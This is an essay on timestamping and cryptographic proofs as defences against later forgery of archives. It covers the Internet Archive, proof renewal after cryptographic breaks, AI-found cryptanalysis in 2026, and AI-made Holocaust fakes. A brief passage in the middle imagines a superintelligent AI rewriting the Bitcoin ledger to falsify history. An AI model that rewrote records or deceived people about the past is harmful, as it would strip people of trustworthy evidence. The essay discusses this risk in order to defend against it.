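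Commenters objected that this leaves out the largest costs. Hashing the files requires reading them all, and *Universal Access to All Knowledge* (Kukarkin, 2022) put the Archive's holdings at over 100 petabytes, at least 2,000 times the size of the tree. Rimkus (2025) gives three estimates, from $1,700 to $30,000, for checking the hashes of a collection of about 255 terabytes in the cloud. If costs grow in proportion to size, checking 100 petabytes would cost between $670,000 and $12 million.

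The Archive has its own data centers, though, which makes reading much cheaper. Edwards (2026), who manages the Archive's infrastructure, reports that it has 22,000 disks in the San Francisco Bay Area with a total capacity of over 400 petabytes, or about 18 terabytes each. A large hard disk reads roughly 200 megabytes per second, so reading all the disks at once would in principle take about a day if they did nothing else, or a few weeks in the background.

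The more serious correction came from a commenter who thought the project would need at least one full-time engineer, at a total cost of $130,000 to $250,000 a year. The proposal's writer conceded that the budget was probably too low. The Archive now holds a trillion web pages, so even the higher figure is only 25 cents a year per million pages.

Other commenters questioned the benefit. One said it would be very surprising if the Internet Archive backdated anything, with or without timestamps. The writer partly agreed, but described cases where the Archive's reputation might not be enough, such as a government that forces an archive in its territory to change records, or an employee with ties to a suspect in a corruption scandal. These cases are unlikely in any given year, but an archive has to stay trustworthy for decades.

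Another commenter noted that an image host might recompress all its pictures to save space. To use the old timestamps, people would then need the original files from an archive and would have to argue that the difference is harmless. Web pages are harder to timestamp because each consists of many files. Gwern's script timestamped only the main file of a page, so a forger could alter the page's images and scripts to change what the reader sees.

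The Archive's own dates also make the project less urgent than the proposal suggests. Suppose the Archive saves a page in May and somebody timestamps the Archive's catalog in June. The timestamp proves that the page existed by June and that the Archive was already dating it to May. Readers who trust the Archive as it was in June can accept the May date, so they lose nothing through the delay. Anything already in a reputable archive can therefore be timestamped at any time before people stop trusting that archive, but nobody can be sure of noticing when that day comes.

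### What the Internet Archive does today

Todd already tried a version of the proposal in 2017. He took the hashes of 750 million files from the Internet Archive, combined them in one Merkle tree and put the root in a Bitcoin transaction. Digital Journal reported that the files included books, films, songs and software, but not yet the Wayback Machine's copies of web pages. Bitcoin Magazine described them in its headline as the entire Archive.

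Todd's team built a web page where people could look up a file's proof. In March 2024, verpcr, a user of the social network Mastodon, wrote that the page had been down for more than five years and asked whether the Archive had made any progress on timestamping. Todd replied that it had not. He said the work needed the Archive's cooperation to go well, and that as he understood it, some people there refused to have anything to do with Bitcoin. The root is still in the ledger, but it can't show that a particular file is old unless someone has kept the hashes that connect that file to the root.

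The Archive has mostly worked on making more copies. Edwards reports that it holds over 210 petabytes of unique data, mirrors content from the Bay Area at a data center in Vancouver, and plans to bring sites in the European Union and the Caribbean online this year. His update does not mention timestamps. The Archive also uploads some collections to Filecoin, a network that pays people to store data and keeps a public ledger of what they store. Internet Archive's *Celebrating 1 Petabyte on the Filecoin Network!* (2023) announced that the first petabyte had been uploaded, including copies of US government websites from the ends of presidential terms. According to *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive*, the latest of these collections, with more than 500 terabytes, will also be uploaded.

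A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the Filecoin uploads also work as a kind of timestamp, because the ledger fixes the data cryptographically. If so, the Archive has been timestamping some of its holdings by accident, though the one petabyte uploaded is less than half a percent of what it now holds.

The Archive could most easily start with new material, because it could hash each page as it arrives without going back to read old disks. The Wayback Machine saves 800 million pages a day, and their hashes would take up about 26 gigabytes, compared with the 123 terabytes of material that come in daily. Timestamps can't help with pages that the Archive never saves, and there are more of these than there used to be. Techdirt's *wayback machine* page reported in June 2026 that over 340 local news sites in the US were limiting the Wayback Machine's access.

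### Timestamps against an AI that rewrites history

Individuals can also timestamp large collections that they don't own. In early 2024, *timestamping through the Singularity* did this for about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books in online libraries that share them without permission. Downloading them all would have taken about 100 terabytes and carried some legal risk, so the project used the torrent files instead, which are small files that list hashes for the pieces of each large download. It hashed these lists with two modern methods, SHA-512 and BLAKE3, reduced each set of results to a few lines, and timestamped those lines with OpenTimestamps. Anyone who has one of the collections can hash its pieces, compare them with the list, and follow the proof to Bitcoin.

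The writer names six conditions for this to work after the arrival of superintelligence:

1. Someone keeps mining Bitcoin with advanced technology.
2. Someone publishes and keeps the hashes of the torrent files.
3. Someone keeps the torrent files themselves.
4. Someone keeps the books or articles from at least one torrent, which takes about 100 gigabytes.
5. The hash functions stay mostly unbroken. (Archivists can renew timestamps under newer cryptography if they act before the old kind fails.)
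6. Someone publishes and keeps the proofs.

The main objection to the first condition is that an AI could rewrite the ledger too. It could do more computation than all the miners combined or, more simply, change every stored copy.

The commenter who raised this also described an exception. If some people had left for space and the AI controlled only the Earth's surface, they could take the ledger with them and use it to check what the AI later told them about the past. Timestamps are useful as long as the forger can't reach every copy of the ledger. The AI in the writer's scenario can reach every copy, but governments, companies and any AI with less than total control can't.

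The other conditions are mostly about storage, and they can fail much sooner. For example, the lookup page for the Internet Archive's 2017 timestamps has already gone down.

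## What happens to old proofs when cryptography is broken

A timestamp can stop proving anything even if every copy of it is intact. Anyone who works out a timestamping authority's secret key from its public key can put an old date on a new token, just as someone who stole the secret key could. Nothing in the token would reveal the forgery, because the signature would be mathematically correct.

A forger can find the secret key for the toy RSA public key (33, 3) by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. The forger calculates $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number, 7, is the secret key. The forger never has to break into the authority's computer, and the authority may never find out.

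Genuine documents also become easier to dispute. Maniatis, Giuli and Baker (2018) point out in *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* that someone who regrets signing a contract can claim that a thief had the key. If nobody can tell whether the signature came before or after the leak, the claim is hard to refute. Timestamping the signed contract right away mostly solves this. Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that an RSA signature with such a timestamp stays credible even if advances in factoring make keys of that length useless for new signatures. But if the timestamp is an RFC 3161 token, it is itself a signature and will eventually need to be timestamped too.

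### Collisions and second preimages

Timestamps that rely only on hashes can fail too, and what a forger can then do depends on which weakness the hash function has. A forger who can find collisions can create two different files with the same hash. Matching the hash of a file that already exists requires a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash.

Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages, because the attacker can compare every file with every other. Since $k$ files form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, brute force finds a collision in an $n$-bit hash after about $2^{n/2}$ attempts, whereas a second preimage takes about $2^n$. For SHA-256, that is about $2^{128}$ attempts for a collision and $2^{256}$ for a second preimage.

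To cheat with a collision, a landlord would have to prepare two leases with the same hash, one with a rent of $1,000 and one with $1,500. He would timestamp the first in front of the tenant and produce the second in court years later. He has to prepare both leases before getting the timestamp, so a collision attack discovered in 2030 wouldn't help anyone forge a lease that was honestly timestamped in 2015. A second-preimage attack is far more dangerous because a forger could use it to make a new lease that fits the 2015 certificate.

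Researchers published the first collision for SHA-1, an older 160-bit hash, in 2017. A library that used SHA-1 to timestamp a newspaper scan in 2005 still has good evidence, but a company that did the same with its own memo in 2020 has much weaker evidence, because it could have prepared two versions with the same hash. The 2024 project to timestamp millions of books and articles may depend partly on SHA-1. It hashed the torrent files with modern methods, but the original torrent format lists SHA-1 hashes of the pieces. If these torrents use that format, a second preimage for SHA-1 would let a forger replace part of a book without changing the torrent file or its timestamp.

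### How to renew a timestamp

Haber and Stornetta propose timestamping the old proof together with the file before the old system fails. Suppose $c$ is the certificate for a document $x$. The owner then does the following:

1. Check $c$, and save whatever a stranger would need to check it later, such as the authority's public key and evidence that the key was still valid.
2. Get a new certificate $c'$ for the pair $(x, c)$ from a system that uses newer cryptography.
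3. Keep $x$, $c$ and $c'$, and repeat the process before the new system fails.

The new certificate shows that $c$ already existed when nobody could forge it. So $c$ is genuine, and $x$ existed on the date in $c$.

Suppose a county records office timestamps a scanned deed in March 2015, using a token signed with 2048-bit RSA. In 2027 the office gets a second certificate, covering both the deed and the token, from a service that uses a newer signature scheme. In 2032 (a hypothetical date) somebody publishes a practical way to break 2048-bit RSA, and in 2040 two families go to court over the land. The judge checks the 2027 certificate, which is still secure, and learns that the token existed five years before the break. The token's date can therefore still be trusted, which means the deed existed by March 2015.

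The office in the next county did the same in 2015 but never renewed. The judge sees a correct token, but any forger could have made it since 2032, so the office has to rely on paper, witnesses and other copies. If the office had renewed in 2033, the new certificate would have proved only that the deed existed by 2033.

The work needed to renew old proofs depends on which part is getting weak. *MoPS* (Weinert, Demirel and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between renewing the attestation and renewing the hash. If only the signature is getting weak, the archive can timestamp its old proofs, which are small. If the hash is getting weak, the archive has to read and rehash every file, because a new certificate for $c$ alone would preserve the date on a hash that a forged file might also match. The Internet Archive would have to renew one token for a root in the first case and read over 210 petabytes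 in the second.

The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard (RFC 4998), gives archives a common format for these chains of proofs, in which one timestamp covers a whole Merkle tree of files. Weinert and colleagues considered it the most efficient scheme for a hospital protecting huge numbers of documents, but they preferred other schemes for checking all the files in one patient's folder.

A timestamp can become unreliable even if it is renewed on time. In *Renewing Cryptographic Timestamps*, Al-Riyami and Mitchell found a flaw in a renewal scheme that Haber and Stornetta patented in 1994. The first timestamp could cover the file plus some extra text that the customer chose, while the renewal covered only the file and the old certificate. A cheat could renew a genuine certificate with a different file, wait until the old hash function was badly broken, and then look for extra text that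 made the old certificate match the new file. Using exactly the same data both times prevents this, so an archive has to record exactly what each certificate covers.

### What AI did to cryptography in 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public. The first was on HAWK, a signature scheme under review as a possible NIST standard for post-quantum cryptography (cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic curves if built large enough). For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw.

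Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody uses HAWK yet, so no old record depends on it. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green is more concerned about how the model found the attack. He explains that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics, which suggests that AI could find more attacks like it.

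The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often study weakened versions with fewer. The model made the best attack on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but an attacker would still need the encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen messages. AES keeps data secret and doesn't date anything, so the attack doesn't directly affect timestamps. But it is relevant to human checking, because the model found the attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

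In September, people using AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

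The best known method for factoring a large number $N$ on an ordinary computer takes very roughly

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

steps. By this estimate, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. Weis said that many organizations with data centers full of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Nobody can break a 2048-bit key this way without a much better method.

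On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points, often in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards rely on hard lattice problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs data. The papers describe a way for a quantum computer to solve some related problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. But the speedup appears only when one measure of the lattice's size is extremely large, and both standards fix that measure at 256.

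CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised current users of the standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to cause harm by making a mistake in a hurried change.

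### The weaknesses that nobody will describe

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but did not say which. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models.

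Anthropic and OpenAI said that these undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The weaknesses affect older cryptography that people use, and not any of NIST's post-quantum standards. The lattice papers are public and concern the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, but they break nothing in use.

Outsiders have had to guess at the details. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites and programs use for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He notes that the NSA told operators to look for most elliptic curves but accepted a larger one, and did not single out RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified that larger curve and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same list with or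 without a new attack.

Some other evidence supports Valsorda's view. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) relays the security expert Bruce Schneier's report that a source he considers reliable told him P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" even for attacks that may be far from practical.

RSA is harder to judge. Steven Bellovin argued in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests AI has made no progress on factoring. If he means new methods, the September records don't contradict him, since they came from adapting existing software to faster chips. But Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and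 elliptic curves are affected. The executive may know more than Bellovin, or he may just have wanted everyone to upgrade.

### Which old evidence is still good

| Old evidence | What a forger has to break | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Email signed with 1024-bit RSA | The mail provider's key | Many organizations with large data centers could do it |
| Token signed with 2048-bit RSA | The authority's key | No practical public attack |
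| Token signed with a 256-bit elliptic curve | The authority's key | Possibly weakened, but the details are secret |
| SHA-256 root printed in a newspaper | SHA-256, by finding a second preimage | No known weakness |
| OpenTimestamps proof | SHA-256, or years of Bitcoin mining | No known weakness |

Signed email is the weakest common kind of proof. Mail providers sign outgoing messages so that the recipient's provider can detect forged senders, and many of them used 1024-bit RSA keys for years. These signatures later helped authenticate leaked emails, although they weren't designed for that. A provider typically uses one key for many customers, so a forger who factors a key from 2012 can create a signed message from any of those customers.

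A signed email from 2012 that first surfaces in 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than the same email in a collection that somebody timestamped in 2020. People with important old mail can still timestamp it, ideally before factoring the keys that signed it becomes easy. They should include the email provider's public key, because providers replace their keys and may stop publishing the old ones.

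None of the published results weakens SHA-256 or SHA-3, a newer family of hashes. The closest result, which Anthropic mentioned in July, improves an attack on SHA-1 by less than tenfold. The undisclosed weaknesses probably don't affect SHA-256 or SHA-3 either. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures entirely out of hashes from the SHA-2 family (which includes SHA-256) or the SHA-3 family. A practical way to find second preimages for SHA-256 would threaten that standard, and the two companies said their findings don't affect it. Their statement is less reassuring about collisions, because SLH-DSA's designers tried to make collisions harmless. But new ways to find collisions do little damage to honest old records.

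There are also more general reasons to trust hashes over signatures. A public key is mathematically related to its secret key, and someone may find a way to exploit that relationship, as the model did with a hidden symmetry in HAWK. A hash has no secret key, and its designers try to leave no structure that an attacker could use. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves, but the best known quantum attack on SHA-256 still needs around $2^{128}$ steps to find a second preimage. A broken signing key also puts every token the authority signed with it in doubt, whereas a forger who can find second preimages generally has to repeat the work for each file.

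But AI can also make progress on designs with little structure. Anthropic reported that its model could recover the key of a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, from fewer than $2^{30}$ encrypted messages in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages. The full cipher has 24 rounds and is still secure, but such a large improvement in attacks on a weakened version is a reason not to rely on a single hash function for fifty years.

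Bitcoin uses both signatures and hashes. Coin owners authorize payments with 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, so if Valsorda is right, thieves might eventually be able to spend other people's coins. They still couldn't backdate a file, because the proof that connects a file to an old block uses only hashes. But if thefts destroyed Bitcoin's price, most miners would quit, and a forger could buy their equipment cheaply and redo old blocks with little competition.

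### How urgent is renewal?

Officials have tried to calm people. The NSA and two other US agencies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but urged organizations to adopt them faster. Experts said they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Valsorda suggests that the agencies' wording could describe an attack that works but is too expensive for most organizations.

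An expensive attack would leave most records safe for a while, since nobody would spend $5 million to forge a deed to a small farm. But a timestamping authority signs many tokens with one key, so a forger who broke that key could spread the cost over hundreds of fake deeds.

Bellovin notes on SMBlog that the NSA must keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while most people don't care who can read their shopping history by then. Archivists also have to plan that far ahead, because they may still need to convince people that a land registry or a record of war crimes is authentic after that long.

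Moving to post-quantum cryptography won't protect these records by itself. Under the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), federal agencies must remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Matishak and Martin report that a June executive order sets deadlines of 2031 for signatures in the most important systems and 2035 for the whole migration, although Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 as the deadline for all of it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. But if an authority starts signing with ML-DSA in 2028, its 2015 tokens remain as weak as before, and somebody still has to renew them.

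For renewing old proofs, CIRG recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and using the highest practical security level. An archive could, for example, get one certificate signed with ML-DSA and another with SLH-DSA, and print the root in a newspaper.

Renewal has to happen before the old system fails, but the date of failure may be secret. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses have always existed, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them. Suppose it emerges in 2035 that some government could forge P-256 signatures in 2022. A renewal from 2027 would not protect against that government, though it would still protect against anyone who learned the method after 2027. This is a reason to renew early and to keep at least one proof that needs no signature.

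Proofs on a public ledger would probably keep some of their value after a partial break. If a discovery made second preimages for SHA-256 a trillion times easier to find, a forger would still need about $2^{216}$ steps. A shortcut in Bitcoin mining would be more dangerous, because someone who kept it secret could redo years of blocks. But people around the world have copies of the ledger made before the break, and the forger would have to explain why all those copies differ from the new one.

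Anyone can strengthen this defense now by hashing the whole ledger with SHA-3 and printing the result in a newspaper. People could then use the printed hash to detect changes to the old blocks, even if SHA-256 later failed completely. Owners of timestamped files would still have to rehash them with SHA-3 and get new timestamps, because only SHA-256 connects the files to the ledger.

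## Protecting the historical record from later forgery

A timestamp gives only a date, even if archivists renew it for a century. Historians and courts also want to know a record's provenance (its documented origin and custody), whether it fits with the other papers in the same folder, and whether independent sources agree with it.

Under US court rules, a party can authenticate a document by showing that it is at least 20 years old, that it was somewhere a genuine one would likely be, and that its condition raises no suspicion. This is a meaningful test for a paper deed, but a digital file shows no physical signs of age, whether or not it is genuine. A related rule lets courts rely on the statements in old documents. Since 2017 it has covered only documents from before 1998, because the committee that drafted the change worried about large numbers of unreliable electronic records.

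### Why independent sources matter

Suppose a historian finds a photo of a secret meeting and thinks it is as likely to be fake as genuine. If it is genuine, there is an 80% chance that somebody's diary mentions the meeting. If it is fake, the chance is 5%. (These numbers are illustrative.) Finding such a diary multiplies the odds that the photo is genuine by

$$\frac{0.80}{0.05} = 16,$$

which takes the historian from 50% to 94%. A second diary, independent of the first, takes her to 99.6%. But if AI makes diaries so easy to forge that 60% of fake photos come with one, each diary multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and two of them get her to just 64%.

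Forged reference samples misled experts long before AI. In 1983 the German magazine Stern published extracts from what it believed were Hitler's diaries. Handwriting experts had matched them to samples of Hitler's writing, but the diaries' forger had also written some of those samples, so the match meant little. Chemists then found a whitener in the paper that manufacturers did not use until after the war.

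In *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here's how to protect it*, the journalist Benj Edwards (2020) expects AI to produce false context in bulk. He imagines a video that surfaces in 2045 and shows George W. Bush meeting Osama bin Laden in 2001, accompanied by dozens of fake news articles in the styles of real reporters and a fake vintage CBS News segment about the meeting. Historians could point out that none of the articles appear in the news sites' archives. The forger would reply that somebody deleted them in a cover-up, and that claim is more believable if the archives have many gaps.

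### What a hash can't show about a photo from Panama

Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes an attempt to preserve a photo's context along with the photo. The lab, based at Stanford University, worked with the war photographer Christopher Morris. He keeps nearly 700,000 images in filing cabinets, ready to load into a rental truck within an hour if a hurricane threatens. The project centers on "Soldier Screaming," Morris's photo of Sergeant Raymond Cabacar during the US invasion of Panama in 1989.

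A hash of the scanned picture does not show what the picture is of. Anyone could post the same file as a scene from another war, and the hash would still match. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) describes how Reuters showed that a picture of protesting Dutch farmers, captioned as from 2022, was from 2019. A hash also can't show that a picture came from a camera, because an AI-made image has an equally valid hash.

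So the lab also collected supporting evidence for the picture. Contact sheets show the frames before and after it, so a forger would have to invent a consistent sequence instead of one image. The slides have notes on their plastic frames. Press passes and passport stamps support Morris's account of being there, and Time magazine ran related articles. Other documents describe how Cabacar saved a woman and two children under fire that day, for which he was approved for a Bronze Star. The notes and recorded testimony come from Morris, the photographer, so they add less than the passport stamps and old copies of Time, which come from other people.

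Software signs each link between items, such as "is a contact sheet of," and adds it to a log whose old entries nobody can overwrite. According to Starling Lab, anyone who strips a picture of its context breaks the cryptographic bond and so reveals the tampering. But the tampering is visible only to people who look the picture up, not to someone who comes across a bare copy on Facebook.

The cryptography also does very little to establish the date. The evidence for 1989 comes from the slides, the stamps and the magazine. In the lab's sample record, the picture's creation time is December 22, 1989, but the Bitcoin timestamp is from November 2024, so it proves only that somebody was claiming the 1989 date by then. Another sample record gives 1989 as the date the scan was last modified, which can't be right because the project made the digital file decades later.

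This kind of work is hard to scale. The project digitized 131 slides, or about one in 5,000 of Morris's images. A curator at the Library of Congress told the lab that at least one photojournalist a week offers the Library an archive, and that it can acquire one every five years. The Library can therefore accept at most about one in 260 of the archives it is offered.

### Who is warning about the past, and are they right?

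The 24-month warning about photo archives comes from a Press Gazette article published in October 2023 and labelled "Partner Content." In the article, *To protect future newsrooms from AI fakery*, Mansoor Ahmed-Rengers (2023) promotes Archive Anchoring, a service from the company OpenOrigins that does what the article recommends. Starling Lab, which quotes the same warning from "Dr. Manny Ahmed," identifies the writer as chief executive of OpenOrigins.

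A commercial interest doesn't make the warning false, and people can now check it because the deadline passed in October 2025. The prediction that nobody would be able to detect fake photos was at least right about the trend. But unsecured archives didn't necessarily become unverifiable. Hundreds of thousands of Morris's pictures were outside the Panama project, and a historian could still authenticate one next year from the slide, neighboring slides and whatever the magazines printed.

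Ahmed-Rengers also warns that a few realistic fakes slipped into an archive would destroy trust in all of it. The danger is serious for an archive that has never listed its holdings. An archive with an old inventory can show that the new items are not on it, and timestamping the inventory is much less work than documenting every picture.

Jacob Shapiro, who studies conflict, and Chris Mattmann, a data scientist, warn in *AI is Coming for the Past, too* that as watermarks on new content become common, people will learn to distrust anything without one, including everything older. They want AI companies, which have already copied much of the world's digital media to train their models, to record timestamped versions of historical documents so that later forgeries are "instantly detectable."

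Historical examples show that comparing records with outside copies would catch some forgeries and miss others. In 1992 Slovenia erased over 18,000 people from its register of residents and in many cases destroyed their paper records, so an outside copy would have been very valuable to the people erased. But the Zinoviev letter, which the Daily Mail published four days before Britain's 1924 election, was most likely invented from scratch, with no genuine version to compare it with. Detection also may not stop a forgery from spreading. In 1921 critics exposed the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, an antisemitic fake from 1903, but Hamas still cited it in its 1988 founding covenant.

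Benj Edwards proposed a "cryptographic ark" that would hold all the media of the 20th century, including films, books and 3D scans of objects, timestamped on a date such as January 1, 2022. A century later, people could confirm that the video of Buzz Aldrin on the moon is older than the software that can easily fake it. That date passed without an ark, although the timestamping projects of 2017 and 2024 cover many books and films. The delay hardly matters for the Aldrin video, because so many people already had copies, but it matters more for an obscure film that nobody had cataloged by 2022.

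### AI-made fakes of the Holocaust

Many documented historical fakes are meant to attract clicks, not to win an argument about the past. In *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Possin (2026) analyzed 100 AI-made Facebook posts about Nazi concentration camps, collected between June and August 2026. Most told hopeful or heroic stories of liberation and solidarity, using the names of real places. Facebook had labeled only 34% of the posts and 16% of the videos as AI-made. Possin warns that the sample is not representative, since it favored posts about the Neuengamme camp and limited the number from any one account.

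Some fakes are about real people. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers) describes a post with a vintage-looking photo of Peter Kraus, a retired doctor, at age eight. Kraus said the boy was not him and lacked the glasses he wore at that age. The post also claimed he had been in Auschwitz, but he was never there because his train was diverted after a bomb hit a bridge. According to the German newspaper FAZ (2026), memorial staff say some accounts take genuine texts from memorials, then extend and falsify them, which makes the errors harder to spot.

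People exposed these fakes largely with the old methods. Kraus could speak for himself and has a family photo from 1948, and relatives of other survivors rejected pictures of them. AI tools from Meta and Google also identified some images as AI-made, but a careful forger could choose a generator whose output those tools don't recognize. Witnesses are a temporary defense too, because in twenty years almost nobody will be left who can say what a particular eight-year-old looked like in 1944.

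### How fakes make it easier to dismiss the truth

Researchers call the advantage that people caught by genuine evidence gain from the existence of fakes the "liar's dividend". Its size depends on how common fakes are. The historian with the photo of the meeting started at even odds that it was genuine because she thought fakes were as common as genuine pictures. If only one picture in a hundred were fake, she would have started at 99%. Widespread fakes therefore make genuine pictures weaker evidence, even of events that nobody has faked.

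A fake can also mislead people when it supports something true. *Anne Frank statue graffiti image is an AI-generated fake* (Summers, November 2026) reports on an AI-made image of an activist spray-painting a statue in Amsterdam. Activists really have vandalized an Anne Frank statue there several times, but someone who learns that the image is fake may conclude that they never did.

The Network Digital History and Memory (2026), a group of German memorials and other institutions, wrote in an open letter that social media users increasingly doubt even authentic documents. The network did not measure this doubt, and the best-known measurements come from politics. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans and found that politicians gained support by falsely calling reports of real scandals misinformation. The tactic worked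 against written reports but mostly failed against video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may offer less protection now. They are also only a rough guide to disputes about the 1940s, because a living politician has supporters who want an excuse to disbelieve the reports.

In October 2026, the German government and Google's charity, Google.org, gave €400,000 to the Global Authentic Memory Initiative (GAMI), a nonprofit that three students in Munich founded the year before. Google.org provided three-quarters of the money, according to Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen*. GAMI gives each digitized file a hash, a timestamp and a signature from the institution that holds it. It has run pilots with the memorials at Dachau and Flossenbürg. *Google.org und Bundesregierung fördern Schutz vor KI-Fälschungen* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Google.org wants to help build infrastructure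 for thousands of institutions.

Even a late certificate can be useful because of the signature. If the Dachau memorial signs a scan in 2035 and still has the original in its vault, people who trust the memorial have good reason to accept the scan. The Global Authentic Memory Initiative warns of a "narrow window" after which nobody will be able to establish trust in existing recordings, which is too strong for the same reason as the 24-month deadline. The Initiative also predicts that people will dismiss uncertified recordings by default once certified content becomes the norm. If so, its success would hurt small archives that join late, which is a good reason to offer the system to them early.

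### The Internet Archive is losing access to the news

The Internet Archive holds the main independent record of much of the web. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, journalists use the Archive's copies to prove that someone edited an article after publication. If a publisher blocks the Archive, the main or only record of what it published is the one it keeps itself.

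Publishers began restricting the Internet Archive's access to their sites because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive as training data. Lozo (2026) reported in April that 241 sites were blocking the Archive's crawler, the program that collects pages. Deck and Tameez (2026) found in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* that by May the restrictions had spread widely among local US news sites, many of them owned by five of the seven largest local newspaper publishers.

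Some restrictions do more permanent damage to the record than others. The New York Times blocks the Internet Archive's crawler completely, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Guardian lets the crawler in but keeps articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Access to existing copies could be reopened later, but nobody can go back and save a page the crawler never captured.

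The publishers' fear is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The Internet Archive quotes Deck as saying that none of the publishers could name a particular AI company or point to direct evidence that anyone had taken their content this way. The Archive limits how fast visitors can download pages and watches for automated copying. Publishers may also lose a source they use themselves. The Wayback Machine's director recalls a senior researcher at The New York Times saying that the paper had used Wayback material it couldn't find in its own archives.

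Web pages were already disappearing before the blocks. A 2024 Pew study cited by the Internet Archive found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later, as were about a quarter of all pages sampled from that decade. The Archive's analysis found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages. About a fifth of the whole sample therefore has no copy on the live web or in the Wayback Machine. With so many pages missing, a forger could present a fake article as one that had been deleted.

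### Which records can people still check without timestamps?

Most records of famous events are much safer from forgery than the warnings suggest. AI can write a letter dated 1940, but someone still has to put it on paper from 1940 in suitable ink and get it into an archive unnoticed. The nuclear bomb tests that once made old steel valuable also help expose forgeries. Plants that grew after the mid-1950s absorbed extra radioactive carbon from the tests, so a laboratory can tell that paper made from them is not from 1940. A forger can pass this test by using old blank paper, but can't do that for ten thousand letters at once.

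These defenses work better in a courtroom than on Facebook, where people see a scan and can't test the original paper. Benj Edwards adds that people who distrust institutions may not believe officials who say that an original is genuine. Timestamping more files would also do little to get good information to people. An August 2026 article in Politik & Kultur points out that digitization has made more good information about genocides available than ever before, but that reaching people with it is getting harder.

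The protection is weakest for records that began as digital files, exist in one copy or belong to private people:

| Record | Physical material to test | Copies in other hands | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper from 1950 | Paper and ink | Many libraries | Fake clippings that nobody compares with the original |
| Photographer's slides in a private cabinet | Film, frames and handwriting | Only pictures that someone published or scanned | Fire, flood or loss of the owner's notes |
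| Government register in one database | None | Only backups outside the government's control | Officials who rewrite it |
| Local news site that blocks the Archive | None | Readers' screenshots, if any | Silent edits and invented "deleted" articles |
| Video on one person's phone | None | None | A convincing fake, or a false claim that it is one |

A phone video of a police shooting may have no second witness and no original that a laboratory can examine. A timestamp from the same evening would at least rule out a fake that somebody made after learning which facts would decide the trial. The owner of the slides can wait longer to timestamp them, provided nobody throws away the frames and notes.

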